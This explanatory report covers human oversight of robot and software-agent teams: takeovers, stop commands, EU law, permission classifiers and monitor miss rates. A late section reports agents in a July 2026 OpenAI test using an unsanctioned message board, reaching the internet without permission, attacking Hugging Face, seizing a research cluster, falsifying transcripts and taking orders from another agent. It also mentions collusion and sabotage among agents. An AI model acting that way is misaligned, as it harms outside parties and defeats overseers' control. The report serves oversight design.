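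A misread team order can send every robot to the wrong place, whereas a mistyped waypoint misdirects only one. An error in the map can also misdirect the whole team. At the tunnel event, according to Ohradzansky and colleagues, MARBLE's operator had to correct the positions of 8 of the 17 finds that scored, because the robots had misjudged their orientation at the entrance. If the operator ordered the robots to search a marked spot, the same error would make them search somewhere else.

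A preview lets the operator see such a mistake before anything moves. In the OFFSET interface, pointing at part of the mission plan highlights the vehicles and areas involved, so the operator should notice a wrong building. Sixty overlapping routes are harder to check, so a more useful preview might show only the few that come closest to a limit.

Simulating an order can reveal problems that a still picture can't, such as two groups reaching the same street at the same time, but it will miss anything the simulator's builders left out. The OFFSET team used its simulator to test for congestion, but its vehicles still blocked each other at launch.

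Pilots guard against misunderstandings by reading instructions back to air traffic control. Software should similarly state what it is about to do, for example "twelve drones, this building on the map, eight minutes, back with 30% battery." Repeating the operator's words would only show that the software had received them.

Whether a read-back is worthwhile depends on what the team does in the meantime. If the software misreads one order in 100, and each misreading wastes ten minutes for 50 robots, the average loss is 5 robot-minutes per order. If all 50 robots stand still during a ten-second read-back, the check uses 8.3 robot-minutes, more than it could save. If they continue with their previous tasks, almost no working time is lost. When a misread order could hurt someone, even halting the team for a read-back may be worthwhile. An order to stop shouldn't wait for a read-back.

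The operator can also try an order on a few machines first. On the windy day when some of its older drones fell out of the sky, the OFFSET team had planned to fly one drone of each of two models before sending up the rest. A small trial limits the damage from a bad order, but one successful flight is weak evidence that the next fifty will succeed.

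## Correcting or stopping part of a team while the rest works

A good order can still go wrong for one robot. The operator then has to correct or stop that robot while the others keep working, even though some may be relying on it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied this problem using three robots that depended on one another at almost every step.

### Three unlike robots and a square frame

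In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), Sellner, Heger and colleagues had robots build a square from four beams and four corner pieces. NASA funded the work with a view to assembling large structures in orbit. The corner pieces stood on casters and could roll away when pushed, so one robot had to hold a corner still while another inserted a beam.

- The Crane lowered a hollow frame over a corner piece to brace it.
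- The Mobile Manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, picked up each beam with an electromagnet and pushed it into the corners.
- The Roving Eye carried the cameras. The other two robots had no view of their surroundings except through its measurements.

A remote operator could join the team at any time, do part of the work and leave again. The researchers called adjustable autonomy "sliding autonomy". Their software split nearly every task into an action and the monitoring of that action, and the operator could take over either part.

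When the Roving Eye lost sight of a marker, for example, the operator could aim the camera, since a person can guess where to look and the software only searched in a grid. The software kept monitoring for the marker, because the operator couldn't tell when the software had recognised it. In docking, the operator often did the monitoring instead. The robot pushed in the beam, and the operator judged from the video whether it was fully in, because the gap was about as small as the camera's measurement errors.

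### One takeover, step by step

Suppose the Crane can't brace a corner. A smooth intervention has five steps, and each prevents a particular failure.

1. **The operator gets a request and a picture of what happened.** Without the picture, the operator may fix the wrong fault.
2. **The operator takes over the bracing, and the Crane's software stops controlling it.** If both can move the Crane, they may work against each other.
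3. **The other robots learn of the takeover.** The Roving Eye keeps watching the Crane, and the Mobile Manipulator holds back its beam. If it didn't, it might push the beam into a loose corner.
4. **Tasks that depend on the Crane move to a later time or to another robot.** Otherwise, robots that could do something useful stand idle.
5. **The operator hands back control, and the software updates its picture.** The Roving Eye detects that the corner is secure and turns to the tip of the beam, the Mobile Manipulator approaches, and the Crane stays put. With an outdated picture, the Crane might try to brace the corner again.

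The Carnegie Mellon team was weakest at step 4. Its software followed a fixed order of tasks, and no robot could do another's job, so the software could delay a task but not reassign it. The CSIRO search robots use an auction, which can both delay and reassign tasks.

Step 5 also had a gap. *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, a later review of the project by Simmons, Singh and colleagues, reports that the software assumed the operator would finish the requested task and hand back control immediately. But an operator might give up halfway, go on to the next task as well, or leave a beam where the software didn't expect it. The operator also couldn't simply tell a robot to use a different corner piece or build the left side first. The researchers planned to add such corrections, which would take less of the operator's time than a takeover.

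### Who makes the next attempt

The Carnegie Mellon software asked for help when it expected the operator to finish sooner. It estimated the time for another attempt by the robot from past runs:

expected time = chance of success × time if it succeeds + chance of failure × (time lost + time to finish afterwards)

Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of finishing a job in 2 minutes. If it fails, it loses 3 minutes and the operator then needs 5 to do the job. Trying first takes an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 minutes, less than the operator's 5, so the robot should try before asking for help. If a failure shows that its real chance is only 30%, a second attempt would take an average of 6.2 minutes, so it should ask for help.

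Sellner and colleagues found three faults in their software. An operator who handed a task back usually got it again at once, because the software repeated the same calculation and reached the same answer. The software also credited whoever finished a nearly completed task with doing the whole task quickly, which distorted later estimates. Finally, it did not account for how busy the operator was, so several robots could end up waiting for the same person.

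*Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) calls this kind of struggle a "conflict for control" and names it as a major challenge for systems in which either the operator or the robot can switch control. For the operator to have overall control, the operator's choice must override the robot's, even when that choice is to refuse to take over. The robot then needs a fallback for the task that neither of them has taken on.

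### What the help achieved

Sellner and colleagues compared four ways of working. One run meant building one side of the square.

| Mode | What the operator did | Runs | Average minutes per side | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Nothing | 24 | 7.3 | 75% |
| Help on request | Another task, with the screens off, until a robot asked for help | 32 | 7.3 to 8.2 | Better than autonomy for one operator only |
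| Help at any time | Watched throughout and could step in unasked | 40 | 7.3 to 8.2 | Better than autonomy for both operators |
| Remote control | Everything | 24 | 12.2 to 15.2 | 96% |

The gap in reliability is larger over the whole square than over one side. If failures are independent, robots with a 75% success rate per side complete all four sides only 32% of the time, compared with about 85% at a 96% success rate.

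With either form of help, the robots worked almost as fast as they did under full autonomy, and the operators found helping about half as demanding as remote control. But help on request depends on the robots noticing their own failures, which may be why it didn't raise one operator's success rate. The other operator found being on call frustrating.

The experiment is good evidence that a person can intervene in a closely linked team without slowing it much. The evidence on reliability is weaker, because the 96% success rate reflects one failure in 24 runs, against six for the robots alone, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The times also leave out failed runs. Both operators were members of the project, because novices were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training.

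A second experiment tested how to show an operator what has gone wrong. Its 32 participants played a video game between trials, then saw a docking attempt and were asked which of seven errors had occurred. They answered fastest with a clip of 5 to 10 seconds from the Roving Eye, with or without a simple drawing of the beam and corner. They took longer with a still picture, even though they had to watch each clip to the end before answering. Clips of 20 seconds gave the most accurate answers, and extra camera views also improved accuracy. The longer clip may be worth the extra time when a wrong repair would do damage.

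### Plans with interruptions built in

The Carnegie Mellon robots lost their coordination if the operator strayed far from the plan. In *A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans*, Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues (2015) included operator interruptions in the plan. They worked with robot boats that measure water quality, where a few operators may manage 5 to 25 boats and sometimes have to move one out of a ship's way.

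Their plans are Petri nets, diagrams in which circles stand for stages of the work and bars for the events that lead from one stage to the next. Each boat is a token that sits in the circle for its current stage. To mark a stage where the operator may break off the plan, the designer adds a side branch to its circle:

1. The operator triggers the interruption and, if it concerns only some of the boats, selects them.
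2. Their tokens leave the "follow route" circle and enter a short sub-plan, such as going to a charging point for a new battery.
3. While a token is in the sub-plan, the event "route finished" can't move that boat to the next stage.
4. When the sub-plan ends, the token goes to a circle that the designer chose beforehand. This is often the one it left, so the boat continues with the places it still has to visit.

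A separate branch moves every boat in the stage, for instance to a safe meeting point when a crewed boat approaches. The designer can also make the team's response to a lost boat depend on that boat's role. The team might carry on without a boat that the others don't need, but wait in a holding pattern if the missing boat works closely with others.

Farinelli and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with three or five boats visiting 20 or 30 places. In the comparison version, the operator had to abort the whole plan, deal with the problem, re-enter the remaining places and restart. When individual boats needed new batteries, the built-in interruptions shortened the mission by 6% to 48% and cut the operator's clicks by 64% to 80%. When all the boats had to stop, the interruptions cut clicks by 16% to 68% but made no significant difference to the time, so the time saved in the first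 case came from letting the other boats continue.

The comparison is biased towards the new method because, under the old one, the other boats sat idle while a single boat charged. An operator could have given them new plans, though this would have taken more clicks. The simulated operator also always made the right choice. Branches help only at the stages where someone thought to add them.

### A safe state for each type of member

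Both kinds of branch lead to a sub-plan, because a boat or robot that breaks off its work needs something safe to do. The safe action depends on the type of boat or robot.

| Member | What a stop should mean | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled or tracked robot | Brake and stay | It may roll on a slope or block the way |
| Multirotor drone | Hover, then fly home or land | Its battery |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle in a clear area, then land | Its fuel or battery, and the space it needs |
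| Robot arm | Stop moving but keep hold of the load | It may need power to grip |
| Software agent | Finish the current transaction or undo it | Others may already have used the result |

A fixed-wing aircraft stays up only by moving forward. At 15 metres per second, banking at 30 degrees, it needs a circle about 80 metres across, which somebody has to keep clear. Cutting the power can be the most dangerous way to stop a robot arm. Carnegie Mellon's Mobile Manipulator held its beams with an electromagnet, so a power cut would presumably have made it drop them. A program that moves money between accounts shouldn't stop between taking the money from one and paying it into the other.

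A single stop command has to mean "go to your safe state", which each team member does in its own way. Cutting the motors is right for a drone on the ground with somebody's hand near the rotors, but a drone flying above a crowd would fall into it. Cutting power immediately should be a separate command.

Safe states can also conflict when many team members enter them at once. Say 20 drones each have 12 minutes of battery left, need 5 minutes to fly home, and share a pad where one can land every 30 seconds. If they all leave at once, 14 land in time and six run out of power. For every minute they hover before leaving, two more run out. A general stop for such a team has to include other places to land.

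### One member, a group or everyone

The operator should stop every member that could do harm if it continued, and preferably no others. Which members to stop depends on the cause of the problem. A broken wheel affects one robot, a bad software update affects every robot that received it, and an error in a shared map may affect them all. The controls should therefore let the operator select members by shared traits, such as model, software version, area or task. On OFFSET's windy day, the drones that had to come down were all those of the older model.

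Stopping one robot can mean pausing others that depend on it. If the Roving Eye stopped during a docking, the Mobile Manipulator would be pushing a beam that it could no longer locate, so it should pause too. The Crane should keep bracing the corner. The plan can record these dependencies, so that stopping one robot also pauses those that would be unsafe without it.

Often the operator doesn't yet know the cause. It is then worth stopping the others if:

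chance that they share the fault × harm if they carry on > harm from stopping them

Landing 15 drones for ten minutes loses 150 minutes of work. If a shared fault would destroy five of them, and replacing each one would take 1,000 minutes of work, landing all 15 is worthwhile once the chance of that fault exceeds 3%. An operator in doubt should usually stop more members than may be necessary and release some later, provided that they can all stop safely.

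### When the command reaches only some members

If each of 100 robots has a 99% chance of receiving a stop command, the chance that all of them receive it is only about 37%. Sending the command three times would raise that chance to 99.99% if the losses were independent, but a robot behind a thick wall will probably miss all three.

Stopping only part of a team can be worse than not stopping any of it. If two robots are carrying a beam and only one receives the stop command, the moving robot may pull the beam out of the stopped robot's grip or push that robot over. Robots that work this closely should also stop when they lose contact with each other.

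Each team member replies when it gets the command and again when it has reached its safe state. The screen lists those that haven't replied, so the operator knows which ones to worry about. A robot on the list may have stopped anyway, since its reply could have been lost, so the software should send the command again.

A robot can safely receive "stop" twice, but if it receives "move back two metres" twice, it moves back four metres. Numbering the commands solves this, because the robot can ignore any command whose number it has already handled. The numbers also let it ignore an old "resume" that was delayed in the network and arrives after a newer "stop".

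Permissions with a time limit let an operator stop a robot even when no message can reach it. Suppose a robot may work for only 30 seconds unless the base station renews its permission. To stop a robot that doesn't respond, the operator ends the renewals, and the robot goes to its safe state by itself within 30 seconds. This depends on the robot's clock and software working.

The right length for a permission is a compromise. In 30 seconds, a ground robot moving at 5 metres per second covers 150 metres and a drone at 15 metres per second covers 450, which may be too far near people. But if the radio often drops out for ten seconds, a five-second permission will keep stopping robots that are working properly. The limit can also vary by action. A search robot might have permission to explore empty passages for an hour, but need a new one every few seconds to move among rescue workers.

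If the base station fails, all the permissions expire at about the same time. The whole team may then stop in place, as Apollo Go's robotaxis seem to have done in Wuhan. A lost-link rule should therefore specify where a machine goes when it stops working. Its teammates should have the rule too. If a drone that loses its link always climbs to 40 metres before flying home, the others can stay clear of that height without a message from it.

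### Stop and supervision duties in EU law

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will legally require machinery makers to adopt some of these designs. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Machines on the market before that date may stay on sale under the old directive, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

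The text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a "supervisory function" where relevant. A remote supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, with alerts about present or impending dangers that need the supervisor to step in. Several conditions apply:

- The function may only let the supervisor stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
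- It may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational.
- If the function isn't active, the machine must be unable to operate.
- The machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor orders an action.

The machine must also work in a protected enclosure or be able to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Some machines need both. For remote-controlled machinery, the regulation requires an automatic and immediate stop if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, a safety-related part develops a fault, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Under the last condition, the machine may keep operating only while validation signals arrive on time. Separate lifting rules require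 that a load not fall unexpectedly, even if the power fails.

These duties suit a warehouse better than a cave, because a robot like MARBLE's could not go on exploring out of radio range if losing the link counts as losing the supervisory function. Read literally, the condition about visibility would also disable the remote stop when the camera picture fails, which is when a supervisor might most want it. A careful maker would have the machine stop itself in that case. Since the supervisory function doesn't allow steering, a takeover by joystick would presumably have to meet the rules for remote control instead. The section on supervision sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise.

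### Is one stop button enough?

A simpler design gives the operator one button that stops the whole team, which the operator can press without knowing what is wrong. This button is essential when a person walks into the work area and nobody can tell which machines are close, when a fault may have reached the whole team, or when an intruder may have taken over the controls. Choosing members from a list would take too long in these cases. The button has to work separately from the ordinary control software, since that software may have failed.

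A stop button adds danger if it freezes every machine in place. Robots that stop in a corridor during a fire can block people trying to get out, and an arm that goes limp can drop its load on someone. The button is safer if it sends each team member to its own safe state, much as Waymo had its cars pull over and park during the San Francisco power cut.

Even a well-designed stop button only halts work, so it wouldn't have freed a jammed beam in the Carnegie Mellon experiment, where the operator helped by doing or checking part of the work. An operator with no other control must also choose between stopping the whole team and letting one faulty robot carry on, and may hesitate while the fault gets worse.

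The restart adds to that hesitation. If 100 members each need 30 seconds of attention before they can resume, one operator needs 50 minutes to restart them all. Building interruptions into the plan can shorten this, because each member already has a stage to return to. Timing a full restart in a drill is worthwhile, since an operator will probably press the button sooner when expecting to lose five minutes than when expecting to lose fifty.

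## When the team members are software agents

Restarting a hundred robots can take an operator most of an hour, but a hundred paused software agents can often resume with one command. Paused agents also don't hold loads or block corridors, as stopped robots can. However, pausing an agent doesn't retract an email it has sent or a file it has published, so the operator often needs to catch a bad action before it happens.

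As with robots, requests queue for one person's attention, a waiting agent delays others that need its output, and agents running the same model share its faults. Agents also work much faster. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By the paper's figures, they wrote about two billion tokens, or fragments of words, in 28.7 hours. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 working years to read them.

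Adding a software agent to a team only requires running another copy of a program, whereas a robot has to be bought. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 agents that worked through nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. By November, Anthropic had reached 1,000 agents.

Agents can also communicate in ways the operator doesn't expect. Robots normally communicate over radios installed for the purpose, but agents can leave messages in any file or database that several of them can access.

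### Four forms of oversight

People who use software agents in 2026 oversee them in four main ways.

| Form of oversight | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether each command may run | The agent waits, and the person gets tired |
| Approval by class of action | Which kinds of command may run without a question | A broad class can cover almost anything |
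| Automatic checks | What to do about actions that the check blocks | The person doesn't see what the check misses |
| Review of finished work | Whether to accept the result | Outside effects may already have happened |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used all of them. It can run commands and edit files on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask the user to approve each action. An Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users gradually gave it more freedom, perhaps because they came to trust it or because they disliked having to approve each action.

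By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a rule can be a useful limit if it covers one harmless command, but 43% of users had allowed something as broad as any Python command, and a Python program can do nearly anything its user can. Another 5% had allowed every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

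In August 2026, Anthropic began making automatic checks the default in Claude Code. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, examines each action before it runs and blocks any that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

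In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. A review of the finished work would have come too late to keep the report private.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with these checks than under the old default. If an agent worked for 2 minutes under the old default and then needed 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out formula gives 2 / 0.5 + 1 = 5 agents per person. With 18 minutes between interruptions, it gives 37. But the remaining questions may take longer to answer, because the classifier has already handled the easy ones.

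Some companies combine automatic checks with a review at the end. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers review the results in the morning. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a shift from watching an agent work to examining evidence it produces, such as passing tests. This saves time, but the reviewer also has to know whether the tests are good, especially if the same agent wrote them.

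### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented to them. The gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a long series of commands. However, most commands are harmless, so users may have read the requests they approved, and they may have rejected a plan because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous.

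Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the classifier | 137 |
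| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made them block fewer commands, but it can't explain why they missed about five in six even at the start.

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, when they should have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that got past the classifier were probably also harder for people to recognise.

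The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. But users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises an earlier stress test in which the automatic check missed 81% of actions that exceeded an older model's permissions. The testers had deliberately left those permissions unclear in many cases.

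Fatigue may also affect people who review finished work. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Part of that change could be due to better code, so planted errors would be a more reliable test here too.

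Even a good automatic check lets more dangerous actions through as a team grows. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. A check that blocks 89% of the dangerous ones still lets through about one an hour. For irreversible actions, the operator therefore needs firm limits as well, such as not giving the agents the password to the live database.

### A thousand agents and one theorem

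Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reports that its agents worked largely autonomously for 11 days. One researcher directed dozens of them, according to Martin. Anthropic's technical report states that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

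Early attempts at that first proof had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researcher moved them to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones. An agent could then look up which statements still needed a proof.

In the November experiment, nobody steered the agents during the run. People had prepared a list of 60 statements to prove, along with definitions and 47 results from the first proof. They made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. The lead divided up the work, and the helpers asked it about unclear tasks. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

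The safety checks applied at several points. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. Lean checked the proofs.

The main difficulty Martin describes is that when about 100 agents shared one machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The researchers had to stop or restart more than half of those runs. They solved the problem by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

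The experiment shows that a very large team can finish a long job without asking a person anything. But the task was unusually easy to oversee, because a failed proof harms nobody and a computer can check whether a proof is valid. A computer can't check whether a statement in Lean means what people intended, so it mattered that people supplied the theorem. Most work has no check this reliable. For example, a team that writes a company's accounts could produce figures that add up but are wrong.

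### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents to test their ability to find security weaknesses, and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

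The timeline below combines their findings with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team noticed both |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident, but those leading the response didn't know about the board |
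| 7–8 July | Set up a new board | OpenAI approved a restart, and its repairs had erased the old board |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, began stopping the tests and then linked its agents to the attack |

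OpenAI had the authority to stop these agents all along, but the people responding to the July outage didn't know why they should. Information from one team in May could have changed how they understood the outage. Without it, they repaired the service and let the tests resume. The company's first alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

OpenAI already had software that monitored many of its models' chains of thought, the text they generate while working through a problem, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor with knowledge of this incident, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

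In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found small parts that agents had falsified, apparently as tests. OpenAI's technical report maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. An operator should at least keep one set of records that agents can't change.

Stopping every copy also took time. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the family of research models was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. An operator who wants to stop a model therefore needs a complete list of where it is running.

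OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing by default suits software that can stop safely, but 30 minutes is a long time for fast agents. In that time, Anthropic's 1,000 agents wrote about 35 million tokens on average. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would be safer when a pause causes little disruption, and OpenAI aims eventually to have severe alerts shut agents down automatically.

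Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Who is the operator when an agent gives the orders?

During the attack, one agent noted in its chain of thought that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no right to give it.

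One agent had also become a supervisor of other agents, though no person had appointed it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it gave out about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they sampled had received work traceable to it.

An agent can distribute work and answer questions, but it can't be the operator, because it can't be held responsible for the result. Every agent should have an identifiable person who can change its goals and stop it, and every permission should be traceable to a person or to a rule that a person set. Approvals are safest in a system that agents can read but not write to, so that an agent can't pass off its own message as the operator's.

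Instructions may also change as agents pass them on. If each agent in a chain passes on a limit correctly 95% of the time, the limit is still correct after three handovers only about 86% of the time. The operator should apply important limits to every agent directly, through the software that controls its access, instead of relying on the lead agent to repeat them.

### Can agents supervise other agents?

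If one person can't read the work of 1,000 agents, one solution is to have other agents read it. Agents don't get tired. Anthropic's classifier also caught far more dangerous commands than people did. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the tested records from the July incident.

More open-ended supervision is harder. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

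The reviewing agents also often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewer failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. When the investigators asked a second reviewer, using the same model, to look again, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

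GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no case of a reviewer lying to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They still judged that they couldn't have done an investigation on this scale in the time available without AI help.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model judging another often shares its training history and blind spots. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents, so a supervisor drawn from the same group may collude with the other agents or sabotage the work, as well as overlook faults. Using a model from another company should help, but companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the two may still make some of the same mistakes.

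Some agents in the July incident objected to the attack and refused to take part. Their objections stayed in their own reasoning or on the message board, where no monitor was running to alert staff. An agent that notices a problem needs a way to report it to a person, and other agents shouldn't be able to block that report.

Supervising agents can read enough material, but somebody still has to measure how much they miss. One way is to plant errors and count how many the supervisor fails to catch. The number of planted errors needed doesn't grow with the team. If a supervisor misses 7 of 100, its true miss rate for such errors is probably between about 3% and 14%, whether it watches ten agents or a thousand. The safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier in a similar way, by inserting attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%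 after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately difficult and limited to kinds that Apollo thought to try, so these figures don't give the miss rate for every danger.

### When software agents direct robots

In a mixed team, software agents may plan the work while robots carry it out. Grosvenor and colleagues' GURU system, for example, has three layers of agents. Planning agents set the overall direction, action agents turn it into specific decisions, and navigation agents carry out those decisions and report back. The operator sets the goals and limits, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

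An independent check matters more when an agent controls something physical. Besides its separate rules engine, GURU uses tested physical models or algorithms to make the final safety decision. These can still fail if the position data are wrong.

Software agents can change their plans much faster than robots can move. If a planning agent sends a ground robot five new destinations in ten seconds, the robot may spend that time turning around, and the operator's screen may show a plan that has already changed. Designers can limit how often an agent may revise an order, with an exception for urgent safety commands.

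If the operator stops only the agent that plans for a team of robots, the robots may carry on with their last orders. If the operator stops only a drone, the agent may treat it as broken and send another into the same danger. The command to stop a drone should therefore send it to its safe state and, at the same time, bar the agent from giving its task to any other team member until the operator lifts the ban.
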